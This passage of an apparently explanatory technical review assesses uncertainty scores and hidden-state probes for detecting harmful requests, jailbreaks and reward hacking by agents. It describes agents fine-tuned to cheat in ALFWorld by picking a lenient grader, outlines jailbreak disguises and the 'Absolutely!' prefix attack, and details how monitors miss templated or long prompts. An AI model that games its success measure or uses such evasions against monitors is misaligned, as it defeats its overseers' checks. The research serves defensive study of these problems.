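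The anomaly score alone worked best. Using it, the system had to call the language model at 6.2% of time steps to miss fewer than 5% of critical events. Using the sum of the anomaly score and uncertainty required calls at 25% of steps, and a rule based on quantiles required 32%. The maximum, the product and a smoothed version of the anomaly score also did worse than the plain score. Uncertainty alone did poorly, with an area under the curve of misses against calls of 0.290, compared with 0.014 for the anomaly score (lower is better). Averaging a good measure with one that hardly responds to the target weakens the good one, and that seems to have happened here. A logistic regression should in principle have learned to ignore uncertainty, but it failed entirely, which Wang attributes to too little training data and too few critical events. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary traffic,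 so a trained rule for a language model could have the same problem.

Wang did find another use for uncertainty, as an input to a rule that adjusts the threshold while the system runs. After a change in the data, a fixed threshold's loss per time step was 0.423 higher than that of the best possible choice. An adaptive threshold reduced this gap to 0.189 without uncertainty or recent anomaly scores as inputs, and to 0.163 with them. Most of the improvement therefore came from adapting the threshold rather than from adding these inputs.

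## What the scores detect: mistakes, harmful requests and misbehaviour

An operator could use the same entropy reading to look for a wrong date, a request for a forged prescription or an agent that is about to cheat. Only tests can show whether it detects any of these, and the tests rely on very different kinds of labels.

| Target | Example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | The model names the wrong hockey team | The answer differs from a reference answer |
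| Failed reasoning | The model gets a school mathematics problem wrong | The final result is wrong |
| Harmful request | A user asks for a forged prescription | The prompt comes from a collection of harmful requests |
| Successful jailbreak | The model writes the prescription | The answer contains no refusal phrase |
| Harmful action by an agent | The agent picks a lenient grader instead of doing its task | The environment's log contains the action |

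Labels for false answers are fairly direct. Labels for failed reasoning are coarser because the tests on school mathematics checked only the final result, so faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number counted as a success.

Researchers mostly label harmful requests by their source. They count every prompt in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, as harmful and every prompt in a collection of ordinary chats as benign. A detector can do well just by recognising the style of each collection. Tehabsim and colleagues audited two common benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, by hand and found that their labels did not reliably track actionable harm. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues claim only that a detector catches attack prompts, not that it prevents harm.

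Labelling a jailbreak as successful requires checking the model's answer. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful if the first ten tokens of the answer contained no typical refusal phrase. They had first tried Llama 3 8B as a judge, but it refused to classify 33 of 50 answers. An answer that doesn't openly refuse may still be useless to an attacker.

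### The argument for using uncertainty to find harm

Nothing in the definition of entropy refers to harm, so using entropy or instability to find harm needs a supporting argument:

1. A harmful or disguised request puts the model in conflict or takes it into unfamiliar territory.
2. This makes the model's hidden states uncertain or unstable.
3. Benign requests rarely have the same effect.

The idea of conflict and unfamiliar inputs goes back to *Jailbroken* (2023), which gives two explanations of why safety training fails. One is that a model's objectives compete. For example, an attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely!". Training penalises the model for refusing instructions that look harmless, as this one does, but following it makes a refusal awkward. The other is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training, so some harmful requests fall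 outside it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this account a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

Even if this account of why attacks succeed is right, it does not imply that the model is undecided. An attack may work by settling the conflict completely in favour of answering, which may leave no uncertainty to measure.

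### Plain and disguised requests

Rubenbauer and colleagues tested whether harmful requests make a model's answers more uncertain. Their detector, SENTRY, uses a score that other researchers had developed to find factual errors:

$$\text{TokenSAR}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,(-\ln p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th token it wrote, and $r_i$ is that token's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning more. Rubenbauer and colleagues call the score entropy, but it measures how improbable the chosen tokens were, not the spread of the whole distribution. It also uses the model's outputs rather than its middle layers. The table gives typical scores for 50 prompts of each type. The figures in brackets are the shares of harmful prompts that the model did not openly refuse.

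| Model | Benign | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 (0%) | 0.42 (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 (0%) | 0.44 (100%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 (62%) | 0.59 (100%) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 (94%) | 0.81 (100%) |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 (0%) | 0.09 (0%) |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 (86%) | 0.16 (96%) |

Plain harmful requests produce little sign of conflict in the scores, whether the model refuses or complies. Llama 2 refuses them with a stock phrase that it produces with near certainty, so its score is far lower than for benign prompts. Mistral and the DeepSeek model answer most of them, and their scores are only slightly higher than for benign prompts.

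Disguised requests fit the argument better. In the first four models, they score roughly three to seven times as high as benign prompts. However, the disguises are strange. One inserts colour names and random numbers between the words and then tells the model to speak as a villain. Rubenbauer and colleagues disguised only harmful requests. A harmless question about exercise might also score high if it were full of colour names, so the result is better evidence that odd text causes uncertainty than that harmful content does.

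### Harm in the hidden states

Hidden states do contain information about harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined them at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole input, which also includes fixed markers that close the user's turn. At each position they computed the mean state $\mu_H$ of harmful requests that the model refused and the mean state $\mu_B$ of harmless requests that it accepted. A new request gets the score

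$$s=\cos(h,\mu_H)-\cos(h,\mu_B)$$

which is positive if its hidden state $h$ points more towards the refused harmful requests. The most informative cases are the model's misjudgements, because in these harmfulness and refusal come apart. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to accept still resembled the harmful group on average. At the end of the input, they resembled the accepted group. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. This held in all three models tested.

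Zhao and colleagues also steered models by pushing their hidden states in each direction. They gave a model a harmless request, then asked whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden state in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Pushing it in the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. But the score measures which labelled examples a state resembles, and a state can resemble harmful examples whether or not the model is certain. So the experiment supports using probes to detect harm, but it doesn't show that harm makes hidden states uncertain.

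Such probes can also fail badly on harmful prompts from collections not used in training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the final layer's hidden state at the last token. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the training collections. They also trained a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval and benign ones from Alpaca, but it recognised only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. A classifier for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, recognised fewer than 1% in either collection.

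A likely cause is that Alpaca is mostly instructions, whereas the harmful training prompts were mostly questions. A classifier trained on both could learn to tell instructions from questions and then pass AdvBench's harmful instructions as benign. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier using counts of words and short phrases instead of hidden states mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar collections, which supports the idea that surface features are enough.

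### How entropy changes along a harmful prompt

Nikolenko and colleagues measured uncertainty in a model's middle layers. They ran each prompt through the model once, applied the logit lens at eight layers and recorded the entropy at every token, which gave a sequence $H_1, \dots, H_n$ for each layer. Level features, such as the mean and maximum, describe how high the entropy is, while trend features describe whether it rises or falls along the prompt.

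One trend feature, Kendall's τ, compares all pairs of positions. It is the share of pairs in which the later entropy is higher minus the share in which it is lower. The feature with the best results, monotonicity, compares only neighbours:

$$\text{mono}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\mathbf{1}\big[d\,(H_{t+1}-H_t)>0\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the entropy moves in direction $d$ and 0 otherwise. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs and rises in one, so τ is −0.8. It falls in three of the four steps, so monotonicity is 0.75 if $d$ is downward.

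The direction $d$ was downward for Llama and Qwen but upward for Gemma. The argument from conflict does not imply either direction, or that models will differ. The next table gives mean AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each network. "Ordinary" means benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak, and "hard" means the benign prompts in JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests.

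| Model | Entropy along harmful prompts | τ, ordinary | Monotonicity, ordinary | Monotonicity, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | falls | 0.798 | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | falls | 0.752 | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | rises | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The AUROCs in the last column are below 0.5, so the score ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would turn 0.348 into 0.652, but it would also turn 0.941 into 0.059. No single sign works for both kinds of benign prompt, and an operator cannot know which kind the next user will send.

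Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that trends are more informative than levels. On one pair of collections, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.889 in Qwen but only 0.669 in Llama and 0.617 in Gemma, whereas τ was close to 0.8 in all three. The results in their appendix weaken this conclusion. At the last layer measured, mean entropy reached 0.912 in Llama and 0.919 in Qwen. In Llama, maximum entropy at the first layer reached 0.930, almost as high as monotonicity in the middle of the network. These figures may be somewhat too high, because no AUROC in the appendix's layer tables is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers picked the better direction for each comparison. Still, the strong result at the first layer suggests that much of the difference between the collections lies in their wording, since the model has done hardly any processing by then.

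The choice of models also weakens the argument that the trend comes from a conflict between helping and refusing. The names given for Llama and Gemma belong to base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Qwen3-8B is an exception, because Qwen's description lists both pretraining and post-training, and the developer publishes the base version separately. Yet Llama and Qwen have the same mean AUROC. A base model has no trained habit of refusing, so this conflict can't explain the trend in Llama. The prompts were also mostly plain harmful requests, not disguised ones.

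### Does overlap explain the collapse?

Nikolenko and colleagues describe the fall on JailbreakBench as "a diagnostic rather than a failure". They attribute it to overlap between the two classes, because the benign prompts there are phrased much like harmful ones. They argue that the fall does not imply more false alarms in normal use, because ordinary users mostly send routine requests.

Some labels are debatable. One "benign" prompt asks for an email that gets a user to give their login credentials, which sounds like phishing. Another asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, which any clinic might ask. But overlap alone should pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and some results are far below 0.5. The table gives monotonicity's AUROC in Llama for each pair of collections. The 0.53 follows from the published mean.

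| Harmful prompts | Benign: WildJailbreak | Benign: UltraChat | Benign: JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.53 |
| HarmBench | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.42 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.790 | 0.09 |

Overlap could explain the value of 0.53, but not 0.09, where the benign prompt scored as more harmful in 91 of 100 pairs. Qwen's value is similar, at 0.123. The score seems to track some property that is stronger in JailbreakBench's benign prompts than in StrongREJECT's harmful ones.

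Prompt length is a plausible candidate. The appendix defines monotonicity differently from the main text, as the upward share of all movement in entropy, and a published example fits only this version. For the email prompt, τ is −0.673, or −37/55, which points to 11 entropy values and therefore ten steps. Its monotonicity is 0.297, which cannot be a share of ten steps. If $U$ is the sum of all rises and $D$ the sum of all falls, the upward share is

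$$\frac{U}{U+D}=\frac12+\frac{H_n-H_1}{2(U+D)}$$

Every additional token adds to $U+D$, but the difference between the last and first entropy is bounded, so the upward share approaches 0.5 in long prompts on any topic. If entropy falls by 4 nats overall and changes by 1 nat per step on average, the share is 0.30 after ten steps and 0.48 after a hundred. Since a low upward share marks a prompt as harmful in Llama and Qwen, a short prompt could look harmful because of its length alone.

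This would explain the whole table if the ordinary benign prompts are mostly longer than the harmful ones, and StrongREJECT's prompts are longer than JailbreakBench's. The four published JailbreakBench examples have only eight to eleven words, but Nikolenko and colleagues do not report the lengths of the other prompts, so this explanation is a conjecture. They leave a comparison with prompt length and vocabulary to future work. Until someone runs it, the AUROC of 0.941 is weak evidence that entropy responds to harm.

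### Harmless requests that look harmful

The problem extends beyond JailbreakBench. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their classifiers had recognised nearly all the original prompts as harmful, but classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless rewrites as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, this rose to 83% to 100%. The classifiers had therefore learned much of their distinction from the form of harmful requests.

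Alarming words have a similar effect. The test collection XSTest includes harmless prompts with words such as "kill", and 40% to 80% of these raised false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same text as the shopkeeper, so no measurement of the prompt alone, even one that uses hidden states, could tell the two people apart.

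How often benign requests look harmful depends on who uses the system. A recipe assistant may rarely receive such requests, but a service for locksmiths, nurses or security staff will receive them routinely. Comparing matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests is a stricter test than comparing whole collections of each.

### Harmful evidence before the last token

Many probes use only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, on the assumption that it summarises everything before it. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this assumption with probes of the kind used in SafeSwitch, a system that activates a refusal component when the probe raises an alarm. The training set contained only plain harmful and benign prompts. Doda then inserted new harmful requests into jailbreak templates, which surround the request with role play or other distracting text.

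| Share of prompts that raised an alarm | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The same probes detected over 99% of the prompts in AdvBench and at least 96% of those in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' classifiers failed on both collections, so the cause was probably their training data more than hidden states in general. Doda's test changed only the text around the harmful requests, which makes the drop easier to interpret.

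A larger probe did not fix the problem. The original probes first reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers, and increasing this to 1,024 raised detection to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo3. Doda also computed the average direction from benign prompts to missed jailbreaks. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in the part of the space that the probe uses, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction from benign to plain harmful prompts. A random direction would have about 1.6% there for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The missed jailbreaks therefore differ from benign prompts mostly in ways that the probe does not use.

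Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. A program could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, and the probe detected the request there in all 279. Doda concludes that evidence of harm is visible earlier in the prompt but no longer reaches the probe by the last token.

The 279 detections are weak evidence that the probe recognises harm if almost any prompt, harmful or not, has a token with a score near 1. When Doda used the highest score over all tokens as the alarm, it flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the average peak on XSTest was 0.998, although the average score at the last token was only 0.229. Comparing scores within the harmful requests with scores in harmless passages of the same length would show whether they differ.

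A method that uses the whole sequence did much better. Doda fitted two small statistical models, one to the sequences of hidden states from harmful prompts and one to those from benign prompts. Each is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the sequence switches between a few unobserved conditions, two in this case. The score for a prompt with states $z_1,\dots,z_T$ compares how well the two models fit it:

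$$s=\frac1T\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big]$$

Dividing by $T$ prevents the score from growing with length. This method detected 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks, and its false alarm rate on XSTest was 6% to 15%, lower than the original probe's. It detected 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed.

These results favour reading the whole prompt. But the XSTest prompts had no jailbreak templates around them, so the method may partly detect the templates. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would control for this. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and recommends testing it on jailbreaks of controlled length. The method also learns from labelled examples what harmful sequences look like, so its results don't show that harmful prompts make hidden states less stable.

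### Agents that game their measure of success

Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They added actions that let an agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. They fine-tuned open models on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two.

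At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and then chooses an action. Wilhelm and Kao computed the entropy and a reward-hacking score for every token of the reasoning. The score came from a classifier trained to distinguish the hidden states of the model fine-tuned on hacking from those of the model fine-tuned on harmless data. A logistic regression used summaries of these values to predict the agent's *next* action. Some versions also included context, such as the step number and the previous action. The table gives results for Qwen.

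| Information used | Bad next action, AUROC | Exploit next, AUROC | Exploits caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking score | 0.565 | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Entropy | 0.601 | not reported | not reported |
| Score and entropy | not reported | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| Score, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.756 | 60.3% |

"Bad" actions include invalid moves and steps backwards, and 53% of the steps were labelled this way. They are mostly closer to mistakes than to misbehaviour, and entropy clearly helped to predict them, doing better than the reward-hacking score. "Exploit" actions are explicit cheating, and only 2.5% of the steps were labelled as such. Whether adding entropy helped to predict these depends on the metric. It lowered both measures in the table but raised average precision from 0.134 to 0.156, where guessing would give 0.025. Average precision, which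 Wilhelm and Kao prefer for rare events, is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds.

A high reward-hacking score also did not reliably mean that a model cheated often. The model fine-tuned only on hacking had the highest mean score, 0.966, but exploits made up just 1.9% of its actions. A model fine-tuned on a mixture had a mean score of 0.894 and a reported exploit rate of 45.0%. The true rate may be half that, because the total of 184 exploit labels matches the 22.5% reported for the easy-grader action alone, but even 22.5% is far above 1.9%. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score reflects a latent tendency, and that its meaning depends on the agent's uncertainty and on whether the situation offers a chance to cheat.

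Both models had the same cheating actions available, so opportunity can't explain the difference between them, though the score still doesn't seem to be a probability of cheating. The classifier learned to recognise the effects of fine-tuning on hacking, which may not be the same as an inclination to exploit a grader. If the lower rate is correct, the mixed model accounts for about 137 of the 184 exploits. A predictor could then do fairly well by recognising which model is running, even if it couldn't tell when that model would cheat.

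In Qwen, Llama and Falcon, the models trained on reward hacking had lower mean entropy than those trained on harmless data (0.465 compared with 0.589 in Qwen). A risk score that treats high entropy as dangerous would therefore, on average, have rated the reward-hacking models as safer. However, averages over whole runs do not show what happens just before an exploit, and the fine-tuning may have lowered entropy for unrelated reasons.

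### A model that complies calmly

Vicuna shows the same problem with harmful requests. It answered 96% of the disguised requests without an obvious refusal, and its typical score on them was 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 for benign prompts. SENTRY caught only 33% of the successful attacks on Vicuna, while Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier that reads the text, caught 85%. Vicuna has no standard refusal phrase, so the keyword search may have missed some refusals among the 96%.

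Rubenbauer and colleagues expect their method to fail on models with little safety training. They reason that safety training makes a model certain when it refuses, and that a disguised request pushes it away from this familiar response. A model that never learned to refuse lacks this response, so it can start writing a forged prescription as confidently as a recipe. If its hidden states also change no more than usual, the combined risk score stays low.

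A probe for harmfulness might still work. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this hardly changed how the hidden states represented harmfulness. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses this representation and matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B across several types of jailbreak. It measures how closely a request resembles known harmful ones, so it does not depend on the model being uncertain.

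## Setting the threshold: false alarms against missed harmful inputs

Lowering the threshold of a risk score stops more harmful requests but also interferes with more harmless users. The best balance depends on how much harm each type of error does and how rare harmful requests are, neither of which AUROC takes into account.

### The cost rule

Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $p$ the probability that a request is harmful, given its score. An alarm on this request costs $(1-p)\,C_F$ on average, because it is a mistake with probability $1-p$. Letting the request through costs $p\,C_M$ on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

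$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should raise an alarm when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to a 1% chance of harm, so the operator should raise an alarm even on a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The rule assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that an alarm prevents all the harm. If the intervention prevents only half the harm, the 1% cut-off rises to about 2%. The cut-off also depends on how unpleasant the intervention is for a harmless user. Sending a request to a second check, or switching on steering above a threshold, may be a tenth as bad for that user as a refusal, and the cut-off then drops from 1% to 0.1%.

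A risk score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% probability of harm. To convert a score $s$ into a probability, the operator needs the share $\pi$ of all requests that are harmful, and the frequency of the score among harmful requests, $f_H(s)$, and among benign ones, $f_B(s)$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f_H(s)}{f_B(s)}$$

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the odds that a given request is harmful are 1 to 999 before looking at its score. A cut-off at a 1% probability of harm means odds of 1 to 99, so a score at the cut-off has to be about ten times as common among harmful requests as among benign ones.

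Few scores often reach values that are at least ten times as common among harmful requests as among benign ones. For example, suppose a normalised uncertainty measure follows a normal distribution and harm raises it by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Only values at or above 2.81 standard deviations from the benign mean reach that ratio. The table compares this threshold with the two simpler rules that most researchers use. It assumes a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and gives each false alarm a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of 99.

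| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Total cost | Miss cost that would justify the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | none | 0% | 0% | 99,000 | none |
| Cost rule | 2.81 | 3.5% | 0.25% | 98,000 | 99 |
| Fix the false alarm rate at 1% | 2.33 | 9.2% | 1% | 99,800 | 161 |
| Fix the detection rate at 95% | −0.64 | 95% | 74% | 745,000 | 3,139 |

At its best threshold, this measure reduces the total harm from misses and false alarms by only 1%. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, it does slightly more harm than having no detector. Choosing the threshold to reach a fixed detection rate is far worse here, and makes sense only if a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

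Operators still use the simpler rules because they rarely have the numbers the cost rule needs. Nobody knows exactly what share of requests is harmful, and the harm from missing a request for a weapon is hard to compare with a nurse's irritation at a false alarm. Fixing the false alarm rate requires only benign examples, which are plentiful, and limits the burden on harmless users if the calibration set resembles real traffic, but it gives no control over misses. Fixing the detection rate requires harmful examples that resemble future ones and gives no control over false alarms. Either rule implicitly sets how much weight a miss receives, as the last column shows.

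Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for Google's cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative importance of a single false alarm and a single miss depends on how common attacks are. If one request in a thousand is an attack, there are 999 harmless requests for each attack, and one miss counts about as much as 100 false alarms, even though the weight for false alarms is ten times larger.

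The data used to set the threshold included no harmless cybersecurity questions, so these counted only in the final test, with a weight of just 2. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but on 6.7% of short harmless security questions. They consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable. A company whose customers are mostly security analysts would presumably choose different weights.

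### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a much better detector catches 95% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 1%. Of one million requests, 0.1% are harmful.

| | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarms | 950 | 9,990 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, or 8.7%. In general, for a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

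$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and raises the share of alarms that are correct to 49%. Perfect detection at the old false alarm rate would raise it only to 9.1%. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate therefore affects this share much more than the detection rate does. To make nine alarms in ten correct, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. Published tests mostly report detection at false alarm rates of 1% or 5%, so they provide little evidence of how detectors perform at 0.01%.

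A detector can be worth using even when few of its alarms are correct. If each miss counts as 99 units of loss, this detector reduces the total loss from 99,000 to 14,940. If each miss counts as only 9 units, it increases the total loss from 9,000 to 10,440.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of coding prompts. At the same assumed rate of one attack per thousand requests, about 12% of its alarms would be right. That would be accurate enough for alarms sent to a human reviewer, but automatic refusal would turn away about seven harmless users for every attacker.

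### Many checks per answer

A monitor that reads hidden states while a model writes can raise an alarm at every token. If each check has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer of 500 tokens is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}=0.39$$

If the checks were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for a whole answer at 1% would require a rate of about 0.002% per check. Neighbouring tokens have related hidden states, so real checks are not independent, and a rate of 0.1% per check would give a whole-answer rate somewhere between 0.1% and 39%. The operator can avoid guessing by setting the threshold from the peak scores of complete benign answers.

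The threshold then holds only for answers of similar length, as the tests on Gemini show. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly code added around a short request. The first two rows of the table use the same linear probe and differ only in how they combine its scores across tokens. The third row uses a larger probe that adds up the highest values from 20 separate sets of weights.

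| Combination of token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Peak of a running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate peaks | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |

All three look equally safe on short prompts. On long ones, a harmful request barely changes the average, while the peaks have hundreds of thousands of chances to be high by accident. The selected probe was less affected by length. It also takes a peak, but over weighted averages of ten neighbouring tokens, and on the long prompts it had a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a miss rate of 3.0%.

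Averaging over neighbouring tokens reduces accidental peaks in a probe's score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's monitoring system, train their probe on averages over 16 tokens. If one token has a raw score of 8 and the other 15 have −2, the average is −1.4, so a single odd word does not look harmful. However, a harmful passage has to continue for several tokens before the average rises.

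Because one alarm is enough to stop an answer, their training rule also gives the most weight, within each example, to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. In a harmless conversation, those are the tokens that would cause a false alarm. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation gets little weight, so the probe can score a polite first sentence as safe even when something dangerous follows. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through when thresholds were set to the same refusal rate.

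### What zero false alarms can prove

Very low false alarm rates are hard to measure. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five probes on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, and three of them raised no false alarm at all. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^{250}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f=1-0.05^{1/250}=0.012$$

A detector that wrongly flags 1.2% of such prompts would still make no errors on the test one time in 20, so the result does not rule out about 12,000 false alarms per million similar requests. Schwarz gives an upper limit of 1.5% because he uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

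Zero errors in $n$ prompts rule out error rates above roughly $3/n$. Showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The prompts must be of the kind that the system will receive, since the bound doesn't apply to other kinds.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz's main experiment shows how much the kind of prompt matters. A request to analyse a malicious program after a break-in uses the same technical vocabulary as a request to adapt it for a new attack, but a model should refuse only the second. Schwarz tested whether a probe trained on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts can tell such requests apart at a fixed threshold.

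He built one probe for each of five open models. For every prompt, he took the hidden states at one layer and kept the highest value of each coordinate over the first 64 tokens, which gives a single vector $z$. The probe direction $v$ points from the average harmless vector to the average harmful one, and has length 1. The score is

$$s=v^\top z$$

The training data were 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose the layer and the threshold. The threshold was set to fix the detection rate, so that 95% of the harmful requests in this second set scored above it.

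He then applied each probe and its threshold, unchanged, to pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one with a harmful aim and one with a legitimate aim. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them by hand. The main set has 70 pairs, and three further sets bring the total to 450. The table gives results for the main set. "Broad" means new AdvBench prompts compared with XSTest.

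| Model | AUROC, broad | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests detected, pairs | False alarms, pairs | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

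The detection rate carried over well, but the false alarm rate did not. With Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 69 of 70 harmful requests and 69 of 70 harmless ones, so an alarm was no evidence of harm. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the five, it flagged 94.3% of harmful requests and 68.6% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 1.4. If 1% of the requests on such topics are harmful, an alarm raises the probability to 1.4%.

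Results on XSTest did not predict this, even though its harmless prompts were written to contain alarming words. A low false alarm rate on one set of hard benign inputs evidently does not guarantee a low rate on another.

The probes did fairly well within pairs, scoring the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of them. Decisions based on a threshold can still be poor, because the same threshold applies to every topic. Suppose the harmful request scores 5 and the harmless one 4 in a pair about malware, and the scores are 3 and 2 in a pair about locks. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also flags the harmless one about malware.

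Changing the threshold therefore helps only partly. Schwarz kept the same probes, chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarz also fitted logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network to the same training data, setting each threshold by the same rule. These probes raised fewer false alarms on the pairs, between 0% and 21%, but also detected fewer harmful requests, between 20% and 67%. Logistic regression ranked requests somewhat better than the original probes, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. The results show that a threshold set for 95% detection on AdvBench can miss most of the harmful requests in another collection. Schwarz tested only one threshold for each probe, so a different threshold might still work.

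A classifier can learn the distinction from the prompts if it is trained on suitable examples. Schwarz trained classifiers directly on labelled pairs in three models. On held-out pairs, their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995, and the average of the two error rates was 4% to 11%. Classifiers trained on the main set also worked on two of the other sets, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982.

It is less clear that this distinction comes from the model's understanding of the request. Classifiers that used only the frequency of words or short strings of letters reached an AUROC of about 0.95 after training on the same pairs, so the wording of the machine-written requests must differ in telling ways. When trained on AdvBench and Alpaca instead, these classifiers did worse than the probes on the pairs. Their AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, so failure to transfer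 is not limited to classifiers that use hidden states.

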